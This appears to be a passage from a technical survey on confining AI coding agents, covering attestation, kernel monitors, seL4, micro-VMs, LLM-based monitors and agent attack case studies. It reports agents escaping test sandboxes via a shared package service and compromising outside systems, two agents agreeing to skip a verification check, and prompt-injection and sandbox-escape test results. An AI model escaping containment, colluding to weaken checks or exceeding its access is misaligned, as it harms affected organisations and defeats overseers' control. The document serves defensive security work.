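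Most coding agents use models that run on their providers' servers, so only the provider can supply evidence about the model. A local TPM can help show which harness ran. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish TEE evidence about code from methods such as SVIP, which aims to show that a specific model produced a specific output. Sokolov mentions cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations. Omega measures the model and the result in one system, which directly supports claims about the model if Omega's hardware and platform software are sound.

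Measuring software cannot establish that an agent's behaviour was acceptable. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains that when a program has fixed code and a fixed course of action, verifying the software also establishes what it will do. But a language model's actions depend on what it reads during the task, so the same approved agent can repair a bug in one session and follow instructions on a malicious web page in the next. AEGIS provides more relevant evidence because it compares the agent's actual operations with its job. Like Tether, however, it cannot detect a harmful line in a file that the agent has permission to edit.

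Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe an experiment in which two agents were instructed to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed to skip one of the two checks. The program that releases a password should therefore check the attestation result itself rather than leave the decision to a model.

### Vendors, privacy and approved values

Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation requires the company to trust the maker of the TPM or processor instead of taking the operator's word. The maker could lose control of its signing keys or build a faulty product. Physical attacks have also broken some TEEs.

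The usual reply is that a hardware maker has less reason to lie about a particular agent than the agent's operator does. This is persuasive when the two are separate companies, but weaker when a cloud company both runs the machine and signs the evidence, as in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests. Jin and colleagues answer that the developer already depends on the cloud company, so attestation adds no new party to trust. But the user did not choose that company. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets TEEs on Intel and AMD processors verify each other without a shared attestation authority, although users must still trust both makers' hardware.

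Attestation can also reveal a lot about a machine. Different services could recognise the same machine by the key its maker certified, and an IMA log may list much of its software. Direct Anonymous Attestation addresses the first problem by letting a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. An IETF draft in Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* fits this method to the roles in RFC 9334. The method does not hide the list of software. To keep that list from the services, the company can send the detailed evidence only to the verifier and give each service just the result. The verifier still sees all the evidence, so it has to be a party that the machine's owner accepts.

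The hardest objection to answer is that whoever sets the approved values can exclude secure systems. If a bank accepts only kernels from two large distributors, a person who compiles their own kernel cannot use the bank's service through an agent, even if that kernel is secure. The approved list also needs constant work, because every update changes a hash. If the list falls behind, updated machines lose access, and administrators may be tempted to approve updates they haven't examined.

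RFC 9334 partly addresses this. It separates the party that supplies expected measurements from the parties that decide what to accept, so a company can use a distributor's list and add its own kernel. Open-source software also helps, because anyone can calculate the measurement of a public guardrail instead of accepting the developer's value. Most users will not judge a guardrail's quality themselves, and Jin and colleagues expect them to rely on recommendations from a community of researchers. The bank still does not have to accept another kernel. RFC 9334 describes trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and under its architecture the bank makes that choice.

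## Why the enforcement layer is hard to make tamper-resistant

An attacker who controls the kernel can switch off its policy and write false events to its log without changing its TPM measurements. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify, but no general-purpose kernel meets all three requirements. The weaknesses fall into a few classes, and engineers have published at least a partial remedy for each.

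### One kernel behind every rule

SELinux, Landlock, seccomp, namespaces and eBPF monitors all run in the same Linux kernel, whose parts share one address space. A bug in an unrelated network driver can therefore let an attacker overwrite a Landlock rule. Adding a second mechanism helps when the first one's rules contain a mistake, but not against a kernel bug like this.

Linux has about 40 million lines of source code. Any one machine runs only a fraction of them, but even that fraction is far larger than the system Anderson considered too big to analyse. The Linux project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An attacker may need only one of these flaws, though the total overstates the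 danger because Linux's developers count almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the flaws are in features that a given machine never uses.

ActPlane, Sandlock and AEGIS all assume that the kernel is sound. A seccomp filter makes this assumption somewhat safer, because an agent cannot exploit a flaw in a system call that the filter blocks. Stronger protection requires changing the layer beneath the rules.

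### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only what has to run in the processor's privileged mode. It manages memory, processor time and messages between processes, and controls access to them with capabilities. File systems, network software and most drivers run as ordinary processes, so an error in one of them does not give an attacker control of the kernel.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4* (2009). They wrote a specification of what each system call should do, and used the proof checker Isabelle to show that the kernel's C code never does anything else. If B(x) is the set of all possible behaviours of x, they proved that

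B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

Any rule of the form "the kernel never does this" that holds for the specification therefore also holds for the code. One consequence is that no system call can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or keep it running forever.

Klein and colleagues' 2009 proof covered a version of seL4 for a single processor core and assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work checked the compiled program for one type of processor, which removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. Other proofs showed that seL4 stops processes from altering or reading one another's data without the right capabilities, but they do not cover leaks through timing.

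The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, Linux's 40 million lines would take some 50,000 person-years. Language models now draft machine-checked proofs, as one did for Tether, so proofs should take less work. But a proof also needs a precise specification of what the code should do, and nobody has written one for Linux.

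An agent cannot run directly on seL4, because npm, Git and most other tools expect a full operating system. A designer can instead run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and put the policy checker in a separate compartment. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that copy of Linux still cannot alter the checker. However, seL4's proof does not cover the checker's own code. And if the designer gives the virtual machine a capability that it should not have, seL4 will let the virtual machine use it.

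### Micro-virtual machines

A micro-virtual machine gives the agent a kernel of its own and keeps the virtual hardware around it as simple as possible. Amazon built Firecracker, an open-source program of this type, for a cloud service on which many customers' code shares the same computers. If the test script from the earlier examples opens a file in such a machine, the request takes this route:

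1. The script's `openat` call goes to the guest kernel, which has no rights on the host computer.
2. If the guest kernel needs data from disk, it sends a request to a virtual disk.
3. KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, passes the request to the Firecracker process.
4. Firecracker reads the data from a disk image, a file on the host that holds the virtual disk's contents, and returns it.

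According to *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020), the Firecracker program has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, has more than 1.4 million lines, mostly in C. Firecracker also runs in its own sandbox, made of namespaces and a seccomp filter, so an attacker who took over the Firecracker process would still be confined.

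A Firecracker virtual machine starts its first program within 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 megabytes of memory beyond what the guest uses. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker took about a quarter of a second to start a command. The measurements come from different computers, but they suggest that starting a virtual machine doesn't have to take longer than starting a container. A harness that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new machine, would wait less than four seconds a minute for the machines to start. It could also keep one machine for the whole task, as Kairos does.

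When the agent runs in a virtual machine, the host can no longer observe files and processes, only disk blocks and network packets. The guest kernel therefore has to enforce any rule about who may read `.env`, and an attacker who has taken over that kernel can change the rule. The user can avoid this by keeping `.env` out of the virtual machine, but then the test script cannot use it either.

### Hypervisor protection of kernel code

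A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also protect the kernel of an ordinary computer. The processor then checks every memory access against two sets of tables, one that the kernel controls and one that only the hypervisor can change. Programs and the kernel itself can use memory only in ways that both sets allow.

Windows offers this protection under the name "memory integrity". A component that the hypervisor isolates from the rest of Windows checks the signature of kernel code before the code can run. The hypervisor then lets the kernel run the code but not write to the memory that holds it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a driver therefore cannot insert new code into the kernel or rewrite the functions that check access.

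The kernel's data is harder to protect than its code. A process's account, its labels and the policy are all data, and an attacker who can change them does not need to alter any code. Windows can lock data that stays constant after startup, which would suit a fixed policy but not ActPlane's labels, which change whenever a process reads a labelled file. Linux also normally turns eBPF programs into new machine code while the kernel is running, so a hypervisor that accepts only signed code would need some way to approve them.

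| Design | Out of the agent's reach | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 with Linux in a virtual machine | A policy checker in its own compartment | The hardware, the checker and the way the designer distributed capabilities |
| Micro-virtual machine | The host's kernel and files | The processor, KVM, Firecracker and every service the machine can contact |
| Hypervisor protection | The kernel's code | The hypervisor, whoever signs kernel code, and the kernel's handling of its own data |

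### Administrators who can change the monitor

Somebody must be able to update a policy and remove a faulty monitor, and on most systems that is the administrator. If the developer lets an agent run commands as administrator, the agent can also change the policy or remove the monitor, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

Linux can limit even an administrator's ability to tamper with enforcement. Its "lockdown" mode blocks unsigned kernel modules and other direct changes to the running kernel, and an SELinux policy can restrict who may replace it. Both apply only while the system is running, and someone who can change the startup settings may be able to switch them off, so these protections also need secure boot or measured boot.

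A company can also keep the decisive control on another machine. An agent that takes over a laptop cannot delete records that have already reached a remote server or approve its own attestation result. Intune is meant to apply the same principle to container policies. This works less well for a solo developer, who owns the laptop, sets the policy and gets impatient when it blocks something.

### Operations that no check covers

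Kernel developers placed Linux's security hooks by hand, and a new feature can reach files or data by a path that has no hook. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) describes a tool that looks for such gaps automatically. The tool treats each kernel object as "unchecked" until the code calls a hook on it, and reports every path on which an unchecked object reaches a sensitive operation. It found several possible gaps. A person must first list the sensitive operations, so the tool can miss any that nobody thought of.

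A simpler response is to refuse any operation the monitor cannot interpret. A seccomp filter that lists permitted system calls will reject any call added in a later kernel version. Tether blocks shared memory and io_uring for the same reason. Programs that need those features stop working or fall back on slower methods.

Gaps also arise outside the kernel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke out of their test environments. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for internal training and evaluation. The sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but separate runs shared a service for downloading software packages. That service could make outside requests that the agents could not, and it let the runs communicate. While working on their evaluation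 tasks, and without direction from an outside attacker, the agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

The package service acted as a confused deputy. A micro-virtual machine connected to the same service would not have prevented this, because the requests would have left the machine through a permitted route. The remedy is to treat every shared service as part of the boundary. The package service would need its own list of permitted destinations, and each run would need either a separate copy of the service or a read-only one.

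### Checks made before the data is final

The race that makes it unsafe for a seccomp filter to check file names also affected earlier security tools. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Robert Watson showed that several tools that checked system calls as they entered the kernel had this weakness. A faster check would not fix it, because on a computer with several processor cores another thread can always run during the check.

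Linux's security hooks avoid the race by running later, and Sandlock's supervisor avoids it by acting on its own copy of the data. An eBPF monitor can attach at system-call entry or at the security hooks. Attaching at entry is enough to observe a cooperative agent, but enforcement requires attaching at the security hooks.

Human approval has the same problem, with a longer delay between the check and the action. A user may approve `npm test` after reading the test script, and the agent may edit the script before the command starts. The harness could prevent this by running the command on a fixed copy of the files that the user reviewed.

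### Physical attacks

Makers of TEEs promise protection against other software on the machine, including the host's kernel, but Intel and AMD do not promise it against someone who attaches equipment to the memory. TEE.fail, an attack of this kind published in 2025, worked against current Intel and AMD designs with equipment costing less than $1,000. It recovered keys that sign attestation reports, which the owner of a machine could use to produce a valid report for software that never ran in a TEE.

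The first version of Intel's SGX protected its memory more strongly than later designs do. It encrypted the same data differently each time, and a hash tree let the processor detect if somebody had put old data back, but it could cover only about 128 megabytes. Intel and AMD left these features out of later designs so that a TEE could hold a whole virtual machine, which an agent with a large model needs. Customers can partly compensate by accepting reports only from machines in data centres they have reason to trust, but this requires some of the trust in the operator that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

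An agent cannot attach equipment to its own computer. Physical attacks matter when the attestation is meant to check on the person who has the machine, such as an operator who promises customers that a guardrail is running.

### Updates and configuration

An updater must be able to replace the monitor, so anyone who controls the updater controls the monitor. Makers usually protect against this by signing updates with a key they keep off ordinary computers. A signature alone does not stop an attacker from installing an old, genuine version with a known flaw. The machine therefore also needs a record of the lowest version it may accept, and an attacker must not be able to lower that number.

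Installing kernel updates quickly can disrupt work, because most of them require a restart, which interrupts any agent in the middle of a long task. But if a company delays updates until somebody has tested them, its agents run longer on a kernel whose flaws are public.

Configuration errors make an intact monitor enforce the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places but mistakenly exempted one. Anthropic's permission check worked as written. Default-deny lists make such errors less likely because the administrator has to name each exception, but someone still has to know what every exempted program can do.

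### A language model as the monitor

Claude Code's auto mode and several other products use a second model to approve actions. Christodorescu and colleagues object that this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. If a monitor wrongly allows a forbidden action with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to get past a model has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse the same request every time, which would lower these figures, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which would raise them. An ordinary monitor can have errors too, but once its developers find an error, they can repair it and show that the repair works for all inputs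 of that kind. Nobody can yet prove that about a model. A model can still help judge what fixed rules cannot express, provided that it cannot override them. Kairos uses its oracle this way.

### The case study of four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such protections work in four open-source assistants. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a version written for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small one. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restrictions on files and network access. Each assistant ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. To decide whether an attack had worked, they used an eBPF monitor outside the agent instead of relying on the agent's reports. The monitor would have missed child processes and containers that Docker started for the agent, so they had to extend it to follow them.

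There were 16 attacks, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts. Some did not apply to every agent, usually because the agent lacked the feature in question. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied:

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
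| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and network access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default and failed all five tests, including one that checked whether an attacker could change the agent's own code. Nanobot passed all five, but only because Pirch and colleagues followed its documentation and turned the sandbox on. Small mistakes caused the two remaining failures, which exposed IronClaw's configuration and NemoClaw's hidden instructions.

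The results were much worse for boundaries inside the agent. In all four, one user could get another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to strangers. An operating system cannot easily prevent this while one process and one model context serve several people. The designers would have to give each user a separate process with separate files, so the kernel has a boundary to enforce.

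The totals overstate the risk for many users. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the agent already accepted messages from the attacker, and in the other five, the user had installed a malicious skill. Someone who doesn't share the assistant and installs no skills would face fewer of these risks. But the attacks were all simple and direct, so an agent that resisted them is not necessarily safe.

The choice of model also mattered more for OpenClaw than for IronClaw. With the open-weight Qwen model used in the main tests, OpenClaw was open to 16 attacks and IronClaw to seven. With GPT-5.5 and the same prompts, OpenClaw was open to five and IronClaw to six. GPT-5.5 often refused to cooperate, and Pirch and colleagues did not rewrite the prompts to overcome those refusals. The results therefore show that a better model can stop crude attacks, but not that it can replace a sandbox.

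### Eleven incidents and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* maps 11 attacks on commercial AI products to five principles of computer security. Its summary table and its descriptions of the cases differ slightly, so both counts appear here:

| Principle | Incidents in the summary | With the case descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control where information flows | 11 | 11 | A chat application sent private conversations to an outside server |
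| Grant only necessary privileges | 6 | 7 | A tool for publishing test websites could expose an agent's entire file system |
| Check every request | 3 | 4 | A terminal acted on control codes in a model's output |
| Protect the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | 3 | A coding agent could edit its own security settings |
| Allow for human error | 2 | 2 | An agent fell for a trick that criminals use on people |

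How the cases were selected probably explains why information flow appears in every row of the original table. Most come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated how prompt injections could steal data or run commands. An earlier paper by Christodorescu, Rehberger and others used the same 11 cases, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The cases still show what an attacker needed, and none required a flaw in the kernel. The agents had access they did not need, or could change settings that should have been protected. Ordinary file permissions or a sandbox could have removed much of that access.

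The paper also answers the objection that capable models will eventually break out of any system meant to confine them. It argues, among other things, that restrictions can only accumulate. If an administrator replaces a policy's set of allowed actions A with a smaller set A′ ⊆ A, everything the old policy refused remains forbidden. Safety training gives no such guarantee, since improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another.

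That argument assumes that the system enforces the policy correctly, which a capable attacker would try to prevent. The paper attributes the OpenAI incident to a boundary that its builders had not fully closed, and concludes that containment can work if builders apply the principles everywhere. That conclusion is reasonable, but the incident happened at a leading AI company. If such a company can overlook a shared package service, others will overlook similar things.

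### What more skilful models change

For decades, designers could assume that attacks through unknown kernel flaws would be rare, because finding such a flaw took an expert a long time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that this assumption is becoming unsafe. The institute gave OpenAI's models a simulated company network to break into. The network's builders had followed many standard defensive practices and had not deliberately included a way in.

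| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In April, the best model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at an easier network, which had weak defences and a planted route. Both Astra models also did original security research and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests.

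The models had no internet access, which made the task harder, but other conditions favoured them. The institute had disabled the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most company networks and had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. Experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, so the error shows how easily configuration goes wrong.

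Some of these conditions are realistic for an agent in a sandbox, which starts inside the machine and, on most laptops, runs with nobody watching. But the institute tested a network, so its result doesn't measure how often a model could escape from a sandbox built with Landlock or Firecracker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a closer test, in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

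OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. The institute's result is evidence of the second ability. The first would threaten kernels and hypervisors more directly.

A design that excludes kernel compromise from its threat model should now at least state which agents it is for. The exclusion remains reasonable for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes or follows a clumsy prompt injection. It is much harder to justify for a highly capable model that might pursue its own goal, or whose output a skilled attacker controls. For such an agent, a separate kernel in a virtual machine is a better starting point, because an attack must then defeat two layers that share little code.

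### More flaws found, and more fixed

*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 monthly update fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities, including 535 that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Those 535 matter most here because they can let a process exceed the limits of its account. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a higher total for the same update. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing around 100 vulnerabilities a month.

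Greig (2026), in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, puts the year's total at more than 5,160 flaws, about two-thirds of them in the three updates from September to November. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Most had presumably been there for some time, so the increase does not mean that Windows has become far worse in a year. Attackers were already using only one of November's flaws, which a researcher had found with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

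The same skill helps with configuration. During a two-week project, the AI Security Institute had several models search a test version of its own research platform for errors, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. A company could do the same with its agents' sandboxes and policies before relying on them.

Defenders have some advantages, since they have the source code, they can search it for flaws before release, and each repair protects every machine that installs it. But they have to find and repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also use a published repair to work out where to look on machines that do not have it yet. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

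So far, attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of them exploited a new weakness. When models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, most of them also got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. A user who wants to confine an agent today will therefore usually gain more from removing stray credentials and installing updates promptly than from using a verified kernel.
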